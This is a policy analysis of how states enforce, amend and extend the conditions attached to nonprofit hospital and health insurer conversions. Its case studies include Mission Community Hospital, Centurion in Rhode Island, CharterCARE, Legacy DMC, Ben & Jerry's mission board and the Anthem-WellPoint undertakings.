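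A buyer can forecast a hospital's finances for a few years at best, so it will want a lower price or an exit clause in return for a longer promise. Five years may be all the state can get for a failing hospital with one bidder. Ten years is more reasonable when the buyer is getting a profitable hospital with little competition, as HCA did in Asheville. Having no end date suits duties that are cheap to perform, such as publishing accounts, or that define an organization's purpose. (OpenAI's agreement with California has no end date.)

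The main argument against long terms is that medical care changes. Births decline in some towns, and treatments move from hospital wards to clinics. A permanent promise could force a hospital to staff an empty ward with money it needs elsewhere. But a short term releases the owner whether or not patients still need the service. If the term is long but can be amended, the owner has to show that the need has gone, and the state can ask for something in return.

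### How California amends a condition

Under California Code of Regulations, title 11, section 999.5(h), the seller, the buyer or a successor to either may ask for an amendment, but only because of a change in circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen when the attorney general made the decision. The applicant must describe the amendment, the change that requires it, how it fits with the original approval, and what the applicant did to avoid needing it.

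The attorney general must give public notice and decide within 90 days of receiving all this information. The attorney general must also hold a public meeting if anyone asks for one within seven days of the notice. If an amendment changes conditions on services or charity care, the attorney general must consider its effect on the community's access to care. The test is stricter for changes to the use of sale proceeds, which must be necessary to carry out the charity's purposes.

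Although the ground for an amendment is narrow, the standard for granting one is loose. The attorney general has to consider the effect on patients, but the applicant does not have to offer a replacement of equal value. Patients and towns cannot ask for stricter conditions. The California Legislature's bill *SB 1094* (2014) would have let the attorney general amend conditions after the decision in specified circumstances, but the regulation, as last revised in 2021, still provides only for requests from the parties.

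### A request the state refused

Deanco Healthcare bought Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles in 2010. For six fiscal years it had to provide at least as much charity care as the seller had been required to provide, or pay any shortfall to a nonprofit that treated local patients. In July 2016 it asked the state to cut the minimum by 75%, starting with fiscal year 2015.

Mission Community Hospital's *Request to Amend 2010 Conditions to Approval of Sale* (2016) blamed the Affordable Care Act, the federal law that extended health insurance to millions of people, for a 79% fall in the hospital's discharges of indigent inpatients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's lawyer argued that no one could have anticipated the Act's ultimate impact. This is hard to accept, because Congress had passed the Act about six months before the state approved the sale, and reducing the number of uninsured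 people was a central purpose of the law. He also described no real efforts to avoid having to make the request.

The hospital also asked for too much. It provided $1,174,476 of charity care in 2015, or 49% of the minimum. A 75% cut would have lowered the minimum to about $595,000, so the hospital could have reduced its charity care by almost half and still complied.

In November 2016, the California Attorney General refused to amend Condition XI for Mission Community Hospital and ordered the hospital to pay the $1,204,558 shortfall (*Mission Community Hospital's Request to Amend Condition XI*, 2016). The Attorney General refused again in April 2018, when the shortfall for 2016 was $1,653,959. Neither letter gives reasons, so other hospitals could not tell whether the request had failed on foreseeability or on patients' needs.

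Two more hospitals had their requests refused on the same day in 2018, and 32 had wanted more flexibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California hospitals must cough up millions to meet charity care obligations* (2018). The hospitals argued that demand for free care had fallen, and patient advocates replied that many insured people still could not afford their share of the bill. The hospitals were probably right about demand, but the condition already allowed for that, because a hospital with too few charity patients could pay for care at a local clinic.

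The state refused a request from Saint Agnes Medical Center in Fresno in 2016, and the hospital applied again in 2017. Seventeen community groups opposed the new request in the Greenlining Institute's *Letter to CA DOJ RE 2017 SAMC Request for Condition VII* (2018). They also gave the attorney general a useful third option, which was to grant the request but have Saint Agnes spend the savings on other community health programs. Saint Agnes withdrew the request before the state decided.

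### A request the state granted

In August 2012 California let the buyers of Victor Valley Community Hospital, northeast of Los Angeles, amend two financial conditions before the sale closed. The new terms created two funds of $3 million each, according to the California Attorney General's *Proposed Sale of Victor Valley Community Hospital* (2012).

The buyers could withdraw up to $1 million a quarter from an emergency fund but had to return the money within 90 days. They could close this fund once the hospital had earned an operating margin above 5%, and collected enough cash from patient care, for three consecutive quarters. Otherwise they had to keep it open for five years and two months. A bank held the other fund in trust. If the buyers closed the hospital, sold it or filed for bankruptcy during that period, the money in trust would go to a local health fund, with an exception for some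 sales to experienced hospital operators. If they did none of these things, they would get the money back.

Steward's release in Massachusetts depended on losses. This one is better, because moving expenses onto the hospital's books would only have delayed it. The weakness was that the funds filled gradually from a share of certain state payments to the hospital, so both might have held little if the buyers had failed in the first few months.

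### The maternity unit in Delano

A request from Delano, in California's Central Valley, is a harder case. When Adventist Health took over the hospital there at the end of 2019, it promised to open a new maternity unit within five years. In its *Notice of Proposed Modification to the Affiliation Agreement* (October 2025), it asked to drop the promise.

The existing unit delivers about 550 babies a year and has 16 beds, of which fewer than three are occupied on average. The unit lost $2.4 million in 2024, and Adventist had trouble finding doctors and nurses for it. Instead of a new unit, Adventist offered a clinic for primary and specialist care and four more beds in its special care unit, which was 96% full. Delano has few primary care doctors, so patients might well gain from the exchange.

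Adventist could not have predicted the pandemic or the federal health cuts of 2025, but Delano's population had been shrinking since 2010 and the county's fertility rate had been falling since 2017. Low use does not necessarily mean low demand, because 67% of local maternity patients go elsewhere and a new unit might have attracted some of them back. Adventist did not apply until almost ten months after the unit was due to open.

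Adventist wrote that it would continue its current maternity services, but its proposed amendment would delete the whole paragraph on them, including the duty to maintain the existing 16 beds. The clinic would not be due until the end of 2029, when the ten-year service conditions expire. A fair amendment would drop the requirement for a new building, keep a duty to maintain perhaps 12 maternity beds (the unit has never had more than 12 patients at once), and require the clinic much sooner.

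### Three versions of the Centurion decision

Conditions can change even before closing, as they did after Rhode Island approved Centurion's purchase of Roger Williams and Fatima hospitals. Fierce Healthcare reported that Attorney General Neronha called the original terms "non-negotiable" in June 2024. He amended them in November 2024 and again in July 2025.

| Decision | What the state gave up | What it gained |
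|---|---|---|
| June 2024: approval with 40 conditions | The power to refuse the sale | $80 million of cash financing, a $66.8 million hospital fund, repairs, payment of overdue bills |
| November 2024: changes to four conditions | Advance notice of promotions and dismissals for cause; a formal request for proposals for the turnaround consultant, and an escrow to pay the consultant; the requirement that repair money be separate from an existing escrow; a firm duty to supply audited accounts | Notice within 14 days of those staff changes; details of consultant candidates 14 days before the final choice; accounts from an outside accountant if there is no audit |
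| July 2025: second amended decision | $35 million of the $80 million due at closing | $50 million of capital spending in three years, more oversight if the hospitals are in distress, a clearer path to a receivership |

Most of the November changes were minor, as the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha announces minor amendments to Centurion decision* (2024) described them. For example, the parties had already begun looking for a consultant, so a new search would have wasted time. The change to the accounts matters more, because an accountant who prepares unaudited statements does not test the figures as an auditor would, and Steward had shown how much a state can miss without reliable accounts.

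By July 2025 Prospect was bankrupt and Centurion was struggling to borrow. Neronha reduced the cash required at closing to $45 million. Centurion and the new hospital system had to find the other $35 million within 90 days after closing, when he could no longer block the sale to make them pay.

In return, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General, the new owner agreed not to contest his right to ask a court for a receiver if the hospitals became insolvent. That could let a Rhode Island judge take charge before a bankruptcy case began elsewhere. The agreement probably cannot stop the owner from filing for federal bankruptcy, because American courts generally do not enforce a promise never to file. Neronha gave up some certainty about money to get more control. This was reasonable with no other buyer ready, especially as he kept the $66.8 million fund, but a receiver would still need cash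 to pay the nurses.

### Extending an agreement that is about to lapse

In 2014, UPMC, a nonprofit hospital system and insurer in Pittsburgh, and its rival Highmark accepted consent decrees that preserved some patients' access to UPMC's doctors and hospitals. Although the decrees did not come from a conversion, they raised the same problem. They were due to end on 30 June 2019 but had a clause that allowed modifications, and Pennsylvania tried to extend them.

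Attorney General Josh Shapiro asked the Commonwealth Court to modify the decrees in February 2019. He wanted to extend UPMC's decree "indefinitely", as UPMC (2019) emphasized in its brief. The court refused in April, holding that it could not change the end date unless there had been fraud, accident or mistake, according to the PAA Blog's *UPMC v. Highmark and the Attorney General Redux*.

On 28 May the Pennsylvania Supreme Court voted four to three to send the case back for a narrow hearing (Healthcare Dive, 2019). The majority found the modification clause ambiguous, so the lower court had to hear evidence about what the parties meant by it. Baer (2019), in *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion*, disagreed. He thought that removing the end date would impose a permanent injunction on UPMC rather than modify the agreement.

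By June, Shapiro was also arguing for a temporary extension. On 14 June, after reviewing the negotiations, the Commonwealth Court decided that the modification clause did not cover the end date, so the decrees would expire on 30 June (Cassidy, 2019, *Pennsylvania Commonwealth Court Again Declines to Extend Consent Decree*). UPMC and Highmark settled the dispute later that month with a ten-year contract. The lawsuit may have helped to persuade UPMC to negotiate, but continued access came from the new contract rather than an extension of the decrees.

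A state can therefore extend an agreement if the parties gave it that power, but a general modification clause may not be enough. Shapiro also filed less than five months before the end date and lost with sixteen days left. An enforcer who wants an extension should apply at least a year before the agreement ends.

### What to settle in the drafting

The conditions can end on different dates. Limits on selling land or taking on debt should last at least as long as the promise to provide services, because an owner that sells the land early may not be able to afford the services later. Reporting should continue for a year or two after the other conditions end, so the state can discover breaches from the final months.

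The right to extend the term should be explicit. For example:

> The service conditions last ten years from closing. If the Owner fails to provide a listed service, the term for that service increases by the duration of the failure. Before the term ends, the Attorney General may ask the Superior Court to extend it by up to three years. The court may do so if patients in the service area would have no adequate alternative. The conditions remain in force until the court decides. A delay in enforcing a condition does not waive it.

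A buyer will object to the three years, and the state could offer to drop them in exchange for a longer original term. The extension for a breach is easier to defend because it only gives the public the years of service the owner promised.

The contract can improve on California's regulation by requiring any amendment to replace the original condition with one of similar value to the same patients, with its own deadline. The owner should have to apply for the amendment before it misses the original deadline, and the attorney general should publish the reasons for the decision.

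The conditions should name future owners, tenants, operators and landowners, as the California Attorney General did for the Seton hospitals. Barring any sale until the buyer has signed the conditions is safer still, although a bankruptcy court might override this.

Seven days is too short for most residents to hear about a proposed amendment and ask for a meeting. Thirty days would be better, with notices posted at the hospital and written in the languages its patients speak. When Adventist asked in 2020 to drop another Delano service, a sleep laboratory, the California Attorney General published a notice of the meeting in Spanish, *Aviso de Reunión Pública* (2020).

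## Reserved board seats and mission committees

Some sellers and states have reserved board seats for local people because a director sees a proposal before the vote and can argue against it, and a director with a veto can stop it. A notice on a hospital wall usually tells residents about a decision after the owner has made it, and a monitor may learn of it even later if the owner is slow to answer questions, as HCA was at Mission Hospital. Other sellers and states have set up a mission committee, a group inside the company that protects the purpose the charity used to serve. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety in the development and release of its models, is one example.

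### What a seat needs

The contract has to list the decisions a reserved director can block, because a duty to "oversee" the hospital doesn't give the director the power to block any. The list also has to be hard for the buyer to avoid. For example, Mission's advisory boards must consent before HCA ends a service, but HCA decides whether a change counts as ending one.

Directors need the parent company's accounts as well as the hospital's, because the money may go to the parent. They also need their own lawyer and perhaps an accountant, since the company's lawyers work for the company. The owner should not be able to remove them, stop their pay or shorten their terms. Directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so the contract should expressly let them report a suspected breach to the attorney general.

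The hardest problem is whose interests the directors must serve. Under Delaware law, which Rhode Island judges often follow, a director owes duties to the company and all its owners, even if only one owner appointed him. *Liquidating Receiver's Petition for Instructions Regarding Independent Counsel* (Hemmendinger, 2020) says he can still argue for the company's long-term survival over quick profit. That gives a local director some room to protect patients, but a charter that puts them first would give him much more.

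### The CharterCARE board

When Prospect entered Rhode Island in June 2014, the nonprofit that had owned Roger Williams and Fatima hospitals kept a 15% stake in the new joint venture, with strong rights for a minority owner. It could appoint four of the eight directors, and its stake would grow if Prospect failed to put $50 million into the hospitals within four years. The venture's operating agreement listed 24 decisions that needed the board's approval, including the strategic plan and the annual budgets.

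Prospect kept control of management and cash. One of its subsidiaries ran the hospitals day to day, for a fee that averaged about $7 million a year. Prospect swept the venture's cash into its own accounts every day and decided which bills to pay and when. Even if the board approved a budget for new equipment, Prospect could leave the supplier unpaid. By September 2020, Prospect and its subsidiaries owed the venture about $32 million.

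The nonprofit's directors made little use of their rights. The Rhode Island attorney general found in 2021 that at least two of the four had never seen the operating agreement or did not know what was in it. One did not know about the daily cash sweep. Another board member had been a paid consultant to Prospect since 2018. The attorney general concluded that the board was putting a "rubber stamp" on Prospect's actions.

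Even attentive directors would have struggled to see the danger. The venture's finance chief had never seen Prospect's financial statements, and one of the nonprofit's directors thought he had not seen any since about 2014. The board did not learn that Leonard Green was leaving until months after the parties had signed the deal, when Prospect needed the directors' signatures on conflict of interest forms.

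They could not have stopped the $457 million dividend of 2018 either, because Prospect's own board approved it. But Hemmendinger, the court-appointed receiver winding up the nonprofit, told regulators that the Rhode Island companies had guaranteed loans that helped pay for it. If he was right, a veto over guarantees could have kept the local hospitals out of that debt.

In July 2020 Hemmendinger replaced all four directors. The new directors, who included an accountant, a lawyer and a doctor, asked for ten things, among them board minutes, current accounts and a meeting with the chief executive. Hemmendinger reported that by early October they had received one document, a conflict of interest policy that applied only to staff. They hired their own lawyer, and Hemmendinger had to ask a judge for permission to pay him.

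Prospect said it feared that the new directors would pass documents to people who were suing it. The fear had some basis, because Hemmendinger was one of them. He replied that the directors had accepted a duty of confidentiality and that he had never asked them for confidential papers. A contract could have prevented much of this argument by requiring a neutral lawyer to remove material about the lawsuit and hand over the rest within ten days.

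The nonprofit's financial rights ran into the same obstacle. It had an option to sell its 15% stake but needed the venture's accounts to decide whether to use it. In *Plan Receiver and Liquidating Receiver's Memorandum in Support of Their Motion*, Wistow, Sheehan and Ledsham accused the venture of disobeying a July 2020 order and asked for more time to exercise the option.

A settlement over the hospitals' old pension plan ended the dispute in December 2020. Prospect agreed to pay $27.25 million without admitting liability. In return, the nonprofit's directors lost their veto over the 24 decisions, and the new directors agreed to stay away from board meetings while the courts considered the settlement. The Rhode Island Superior Court's *Stipulation of Dismissal* later ended the claims against Prospect and the earlier local directors, so no judge decided whether those directors had failed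 in their duties.

The pensioners probably needed the money more than the nonprofit needed its seats. But the veto mainly protected patients, and the people who gave it up represented pensioners and creditors. The parties should not be able to trade away a reserved power of this kind without the attorney general's consent.

Attorney General Neronha tried to fix the board with his 2021 conditions, which reserved 40% to 49% of the seats for local people and required a majority of the board to approve the 24 decisions. Local directors could now speak and vote, but Prospect's directors could outvote them. When the hospitals' suppliers were going unpaid two years later, Neronha relied on the escrow and a lawsuit. For the sale to Centurion, the Rhode Island Attorney General again reserved seats for independent community directors, this time 40%, and also required an advisory board of patients and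 families.

### Legacy DMC in Detroit

Detroit Medical Center was a nonprofit hospital system with a poor credit rating and aging buildings. Michigan's hospital finance authority had issued no tax-exempt bonds for it since 1998, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General DMC Report*. In 2010 the system agreed to sell its hospitals to Vanguard, a for-profit chain that promised to spend $850 million on them in five years. The attorney general required the seller to continue as a nonprofit, Legacy DMC, to monitor Vanguard's performance, according to AP's *Michigan attorney general OKs DMC-Vanguard deal* (2010).

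Local people also got seats, but these carried little power. Vanguard set up an advisory board of up to 11 members for the Detroit system and appointed the majority, while Legacy DMC appointed the rest. The advisory board could recommend budgets, but it worked under the "overall control and direction" of the buyer's board. The contract only required the advisory board to exist for ten years.

Legacy DMC's rights as the seller were much stronger. For ten years Vanguard needed Legacy DMC's consent to close or sell a hospital or to drop a listed core service. Vanguard also needed consent to shrink any of 15 named building projects by more than 10% or $5 million. If Vanguard fell behind on those projects in any year, it had to put the missing amount into escrow. If it didn't, Legacy DMC could claim up to 400,000 Vanguard shares for a cent each. The contract, reproduced in Legacy DMC's *2018 Annual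 Reports* (2019), let Vanguard replace the share rights with an unsecured promise to pay if it wanted to go public.

The escrow worked at first. In 2011 Vanguard spent $38.2 million of the $80 million due on the projects and deposited the other $41.8 million in escrow, according to *Vanguard Health Systems Falls Short in Detroit Medical Center Capital Funding* (Becker's Hospital Review). Legacy DMC did not have to prove harm or go to court.

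In 2013 Tenet Healthcare, a larger chain, bought Vanguard. The limit on sales covered the hospitals and the companies that owned them, so it apparently did not apply to a purchase of their parent company. Tenet accepted Vanguard's promises. But Legacy DMC (2014) noted that the monitoring agreement had also covered its representation on Vanguard's board, and a seat there presumably mattered little once Tenet's board was making the important decisions.

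By the end of 2015, Tenet, the owner, had spent $420 million of the $500 million due on the building projects. It failed to make the required escrow deposit, and by 2018 the share rights no longer applied. The parties settled in 2017, when Tenet agreed to buy $2.3 million of emergency department equipment for two hospitals, about 3% of the $80 million shortfall. Borrowing $80 million for one year at 4% interest, for example, would have cost $3.2 million, so Tenet may have saved money by missing the deadline.

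Tenet did finish the Detroit projects, some of them three years late. Spending on them reached $545 million in 2018, when Tenet completed a tower at the children's hospital for more than $170 million. Routine capital spending had reached $346 million by 2015, just short of the promised $350 million. The settlement was lenient, but it's hard to say that patients lost much beyond the delay.

The later dispute was over research. The contract committed the buyer to "supporting Seller's historic research mission" without specifying an amount. Legacy DMC repeatedly asked what Tenet was spending, did not get the figures, and concluded in May 2019 that Tenet was not complying. It also warned that failed inspections and layoffs might be weakening the hospitals. According to Bridge Michigan, the hospitals' chief executive, Anthony Tedeschi, answered that the system was far stronger than in 2010 and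 that the report would damage it.

Attorney General Dana Nessel said she was concerned but saw no "actionable breach". This may be partly because a separate agreement gave the attorney general extra rights to enforce only eight of the buyer's twenty promises. Those eight covered charity care, capital spending and keeping the hospitals, but not research or education. The main remedies for the other twelve were mediation and arbitration. The most serious breach Legacy DMC had found was of a promise outside that agreement.

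Confidentiality also weakened the link between the monitor and the attorney general, and a monitor is much less useful if it cannot show its evidence to the enforcer. The Michigan Attorney General's *Legacy DMC 2011 Annual Report on VHS of Michigan* (2012) shows that Vanguard marked six attachments to its first annual report as confidential and that the attorney general's office did not receive them.

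All six hospitals stayed open and kept their core services through 2018, and Legacy DMC was satisfied with the hospitals' charity care. When the ten years ended, Tenet could sell hospitals and no longer had to support research or teaching. The contract required the two sides to negotiate an extension only for charity care. Bridge Michigan reported that Tenet offered to extend the charity care policies indefinitely.

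### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's has the most litigated mission board in the United States. The ice cream maker was a for-profit company with public shareholders when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, so no attorney general set conditions on the sale. But the sellers wanted to protect the company's purpose after losing ownership, as a charity's directors might.

The merger agreement created an independent board inside the subsidiary. Most of its members choose their own successors, and it has primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept primary responsibility for finance and operations. The agreement had no end date. The arrangement worked with little open conflict for two decades, perhaps because few decisions clearly belonged to both sides.

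In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The board treated this as a question of social mission, but Unilever considered sales an operational matter. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. The board sued within a week. It also said that Unilever had stopped paying the directors.

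In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to block the arrangement because he found the threatened harm to the brand too speculative. The parties settled that December. The board had a recognized power and the means to sue over it, but Unilever had completed the sale before a judge heard the case. If Unilever had been required to give the board 30 days' notice, the board could have asked for an order blocking the sale before it closed.

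The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by silencing its statements about Gaza. In March 2025 it added that Unilever had decided to remove the subsidiary's chief executive over his support for its activism, without the consultation the merger agreement required. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September, saying the company had lost its independence.

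In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as a new listed company, Magnum. Magnum had commissioned an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a related charity, and said the audit found weak financial controls. It declared that the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, then introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which she had already exceeded. Mittal rejected the criticism.

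A nine-year term limit is normal good practice, and a board that chooses its own members can become stale. But if the owner can impose a limit during a lawsuit, it can remove the board members suing it. By early 2026, more than three years after the first suit, no court had given a final ruling on where the board's authority ends. A contract should set term limits at the start and let the owner change them only with the consent of the directors or an outsider.

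### The owner's case against split control

Owners can reasonably object to these arrangements because they supply the money and bear the losses, and a struggling hospital may need to borrow or cut a service within weeks. Prospect contributed an average of $14.7 million a year to the Rhode Island hospitals beyond what they earned. After the fight over the new directors began, the hospitals' board held no regular meetings for the rest of 2020, in the middle of a pandemic. Several American states sold or restricted their holdings in Unilever over the Ben & Jerry's announcement, though Unilever had not made the decision.

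The risk of deadlock is a good argument against giving reserved directors a veto over the annual budget, because a hospital needs a budget every year and a deadlock would hurt patients. The argument is much weaker against a veto over selling the land, guaranteeing the parent's debts or sending money to the parent, because a well-run hospital rarely has to do any of those overnight. The contract can give the directors ten days to answer, count silence as consent, and send disagreements to an arbitrator who must decide within three weeks. It can also let the owner borrow a fixed amount without consent to meet payroll.

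### Which powers held

Consent rights have the best record, though it is thin. None of the six Detroit hospitals closed or was sold while Legacy DMC's consent was required, but Tenet said in 2019 that it was not considering a sale, so the power may never have been tested. The contract also let the owner sell any of a hospital's property without consent as long as the hospital kept running, which would probably have allowed a sale-leaseback like Steward's.

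Automatic payments worked while the owner chose to make them, but failed in Detroit when Tenet missed a deposit and Legacy DMC accepted a small settlement. The Ben & Jerry's board and the Rhode Island nonprofit used their right to sue to reach settlements, but neither regained the control it had lost. Rights to information worked least well, because the owners in Rhode Island and Detroit could delay or refuse to provide it with little immediate penalty. Charging the owner a fixed daily amount for late records, or barring it from taking money out until it delivers them, would penalize delay and refusal immediately.

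Who held the reserved seats mattered as much as the powers attached to them. CharterCARE's first local directors had a veto but did not use it to question where the cash was going. The attorney general should be able to enforce these directors' rights directly and replace directors who ignore them. New directors should get the operating agreement, the parent's latest accounts and an hour with an independent lawyer before their first vote.

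## Conditions on converted health insurers

When a nonprofit health insurer converts, the successor foundation may well receive about 80% of the new company's stock. In the main Blue Cross cases, the foundation could not use its votes to run the company and had to sell most of the shares within a few years. Without these restrictions, a charity that owned 80% of a company would normally choose the whole board and would not need reserved seats.

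### Stock and premiums instead of services

Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans are local insurers that license those names from a national association. An insurer's value lies mostly in its members, reserves and name. A conversion may turn the nonprofit into a stock company without a cash buyer, in which case the foundation gets shares. Insurers have no emergency departments to keep open, so the conditions that apply after closing are mostly about who votes the shares, how much money a parent company can take out, and what members pay.

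The attorney general also shares enforcement with the regulator that licenses the insurer, usually an insurance commissioner. In Missouri, both offices signed RightCHOICE Managed Care's *Amended and Restated Settlement Agreement*.

A licensing regulator does not always protect the charity's money. Georgia approved a Blue Cross conversion in 1996 without assessing what the plan owed to charity, and nine consumer groups took legal action the next year, according to Consumer Reports (2013). California's regulators, by contrast, required Blue Cross of California to dedicate its 80% stake in WellPoint, its for-profit subsidiary, to charity. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) reports that two new foundations received more than $3.2 billion in cash and stock.

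### The voting trust in Missouri

In the 1990s the nonprofit Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, RightCHOICE Managed Care. According to the magazine Managed Care, Attorney General Jay Nixon argued that the nonprofit had shifted as much as $500 million of charitable assets, and the nonprofit denied it.

A 1998 settlement promised RightCHOICE stock to a foundation but let Blue Cross keep the voting rights. After hearings on the flaws in that deal, officials and consumer advocates worked out a better one. The new Missouri Foundation for Health would get $12.8 million in cash and about 15 million shares, then worth about $200 million, according to *Missouri Blue Cross health care foundation is held out as national model*.

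When the deal closed on 30 November 2000, the foundation owned 80.1% of the company. Under RightCHOICE Managed Care's *Voting Trust and Divestiture Agreement* (2000), the foundation could hold just under 5% of the votes directly. It had to put its other 14,029,536 shares into a voting trust, in which a trustee votes the shares by fixed rules while the owner keeps the dividends and any sale proceeds. The trustee was a Delaware bank that the company could replace.

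| Decision | How the trustee had to vote |
|---|---|
| Electing directors | For candidates approved by an independent majority of the board |
| Removing a director or changing the charter | Against, unless that majority agreed |
| A merger that would transfer control, once the board had approved it | As the foundation directed |
| Anything else | As the board recommended |

The foundation also agreed not to nominate directors, encourage other people's candidates or look for a buyer for the company.

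The foundation had to reduce its stake to below 50% within three years and below 20% within five. If the total number of shares stayed the same, that meant selling about 5.6 million shares by November 2003 and another 5.6 million by November 2005. If the foundation missed a deadline, the company would sell the excess shares and pass on the proceeds. Until the sale, the trustee would vote those shares on any merger in proportion to the other shareholders' votes, so the foundation would lose its only real say in how they were voted. The foundation could ask for more time if selling would hurt it, but the Blue Cross association could refuse.

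WellPoint bought RightCHOICE before the foundation reached the first deadline. A notice from the FTC, the federal antitrust agency, lists the foundation as the acquired party, so the foundation presumably still held a majority. WellPoint Health Networks' *Voting Trust Agreement* (2002) set up a new trust with the foundation in January 2002, which suggests that WellPoint paid partly in its own stock.

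### What the separation protects and costs

The Blue Cross association insisted on these limits. A plan that uses the Blue Cross name must not let an outsider take control, as Sivesind (1999) explained in a letter for WellPoint. RightCHOICE would probably have been worth much less without the name, so the foundation gave up control partly to protect the value of its shares.

Selling also reduces the foundation's risk. In April 1998 one of the California foundations planned to sell 7 million WellPoint shares for about $470 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998). The sale would leave it with 22.9 million shares, worth about $1.5 billion at that price. A 20% fall in the stock would still cost it about $300 million that it could have spent on grants.

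A foundation that depends on an insurer's profits gains when the insurer charges more, which is another reason to sell. When the Missouri deal closed, one participant told the Springfield Business Journal that the interests of RightCHOICE and the foundation were "uniquely aligned". This alignment was good for the foundation's endowment but less clearly good for people paying RightCHOICE's premiums.

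The main drawback is that the foundation could not use its shares to protect those people. It could not propose a director who wanted lower premiums, or vote out a board that ignored the state's conditions. It could still join a lawsuit arguing that the board should seek bids for the company, so the agreement left it better able to pursue a high price for the company than to make the company behave well.

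A fixed deadline can also cost the foundation money by forcing it to sell when the price is low. If RightCHOICE's stock had been 20% below its 2000 value at the first deadline, the 5.6 million shares would have brought in about $15 million less.

A state therefore can't count on a foundation like this one to police the insurer as a shareholder, and needs enforceable promises from the company itself. (The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.)

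### What California obtained from Anthem

California got such promises in 2004, when the Indiana insurer Anthem was buying WellPoint. Blue Cross of California had converted eight years earlier. Anthem and WellPoint were both for-profit, but Anthem needed the state's approval to take control of WellPoint's California insurers.

The Department of Managed Health Care, under Cindy Ehnes, oversaw about 90% of the company's California members, and Insurance Commissioner John Garamendi oversaw the rest. In July Ehnes approved the deal and Garamendi rejected his part of it on the same day, according to KFF Health News' *California Insurance Commissioner Blocks Part of Anthem-WellPoint Deal*. Garamendi couldn't block the whole merger, but he could keep Anthem from acquiring the smaller insurer. By November he had obtained another $50 million in donations and $100 million in investments, so having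 a second regulator helped the state.

The main promises are in Blue Cross of California's *Undertakings to California Department of Managed Health Care* (2004) and Anthem's *Undertakings to California Department of Insurance*:

| Promise | Length | How the state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums will not rise because of the merger | At least three years, and longer if Anthem still owed the merger debt | Annual certificates, actuaries' memorandums, audits |
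| Blue Cross will pay its parent at most 79% of the previous year's operating income | 2004 to 2006 | Financial filings |
| Blue Cross will keep enough capital and liquid assets after any dividend | No end date in the text | Quarterly filings |
| Spending on quality programs will rise by at least 50% | By the end of the merger debt period | Annual compliance report |
| The company will invest $200 million in health facilities for poor communities | 20 years | Progress reports |
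| The company will give $65 million for clinics, nurse training and enrolling people in public insurance | Three years for $15 million of it | Reports and payment records |

The enforcement terms were strong. The department could fine the company, freeze enrollment or ask a court for specific performance. Blue Cross had to pay for compliance audits and report every year on each undertaking.

### Did the merger raise premiums?

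The promise on premiums was hard to test because it depended on why premiums rose. They rise every year for many reasons, and nobody could observe what Blue Cross would have charged without the merger.

In 2005 Blue Cross's premiums rose by an average of 8% for small groups and 13% for individuals. California Healthline's *Premium Increases Did Not Pay for WellPoint Acquisition, Audit Finds* reports that an independent auditor working for the state found these increases in line with medical inflation and similar to those before the merger. That is evidence in the company's favor, but the department's deputy director said state law did not let it challenge the company's actuarial assumptions. The audit could therefore check whether Blue Cross had changed its method of setting premiums, but not whether the method was sound.

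Outsiders also could not easily tell when the promise ended. It lasted until Anthem had repaid as much debt as it borrowed for the merger, not counting most refinancing. A policyholder whose premium rose in 2009 would have needed several years of Anthem's loan records to know whether the promise still applied.

### The $950 million dividend

The dividend limits were specific figures, but they led to a bigger dispute. In May 2007 Blue Cross paid its parent $950 million, although state officials said the limit was $141 million. Ehnes complained that the company was treating California as "its own ATM machine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint dividend is questioned*.

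The company replied that the merger agreement did not limit the 2007 dividend. It was right about the 79% cap, which covered only payments made in 2004, 2005 and 2006. Blue Cross described the dividend as earnings it had accumulated over several years, so the cap may simply have delayed some of the payments.

The tests for capital and liquid assets had no end date in the text, and the $141 million presumably came from one of them. Ehnes said Blue Cross appeared to have changed how it accounted for some assets after her department objected, but the company denied this. The liquidity test counted short-term investments but not long-term ones, so reclassifying assets could have allowed a larger dividend without adding any money.

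The 79% cap also had a drafting problem. The parties derived the percentage from net income, which is after tax, but applied it to operating income, which is often larger. Applied to 2003 net income, the cap allowed $362.9 million, just above the 2004 dividend of $350 million. The 2005 dividend was $518 million, which would have required 2004 income of about $656 million, 43% more than 2003 net income. Income may have grown that fast, but whether the company complied could have depended on which measure was used.

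In August 2007 the department held a public hearing on whether Blue Cross had kept its promises. By then the department had received more than 4,100 calls and complaints about the company since the merger. Ehnes expected a decision within three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross undergoes exam*. The department does not appear to have published one. The company's annual compliance reports do not appear to be public either, so outsiders can't tell whether Blue Cross met promises such as the one on quality spending.

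In 2010 the Los Angeles Times' *As Anthem Blue Cross sends profit to WellPoint, it plans hefty rate* reported that neither regulator had ever found anything wrong with the profits WellPoint collected. Anthem Blue Cross was then raising some individual premiums by up to 39%. The article also reported that the dividend limits had expired at the end of 2007, but that was not the cap's last year, and the tests had no end date. Perhaps the department agreed to end the limits.

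The promises to spend money have the best record, though the company itself reported it. By May 2007 the company reported that it had paid all of the $65 million and invested more than $170 million of the $200 million. Anthem Blue Cross announced in 2020 that the investments had passed $400 million. The investments were mostly loans, which the undertakings required to earn a competitive return, so they cost the company much less than gifts of the same size.

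### Are insurers easier to hold to their promises?

The state has better enforcement tools against an insurer than against a hospital. Revoking a hospital's license closes the hospital, but an insurance regulator can freeze enrollment while existing members keep their coverage. Insurers also file detailed accounts every quarter, whereas the hospital chain Steward withheld its systemwide accounts from Massachusetts for years.

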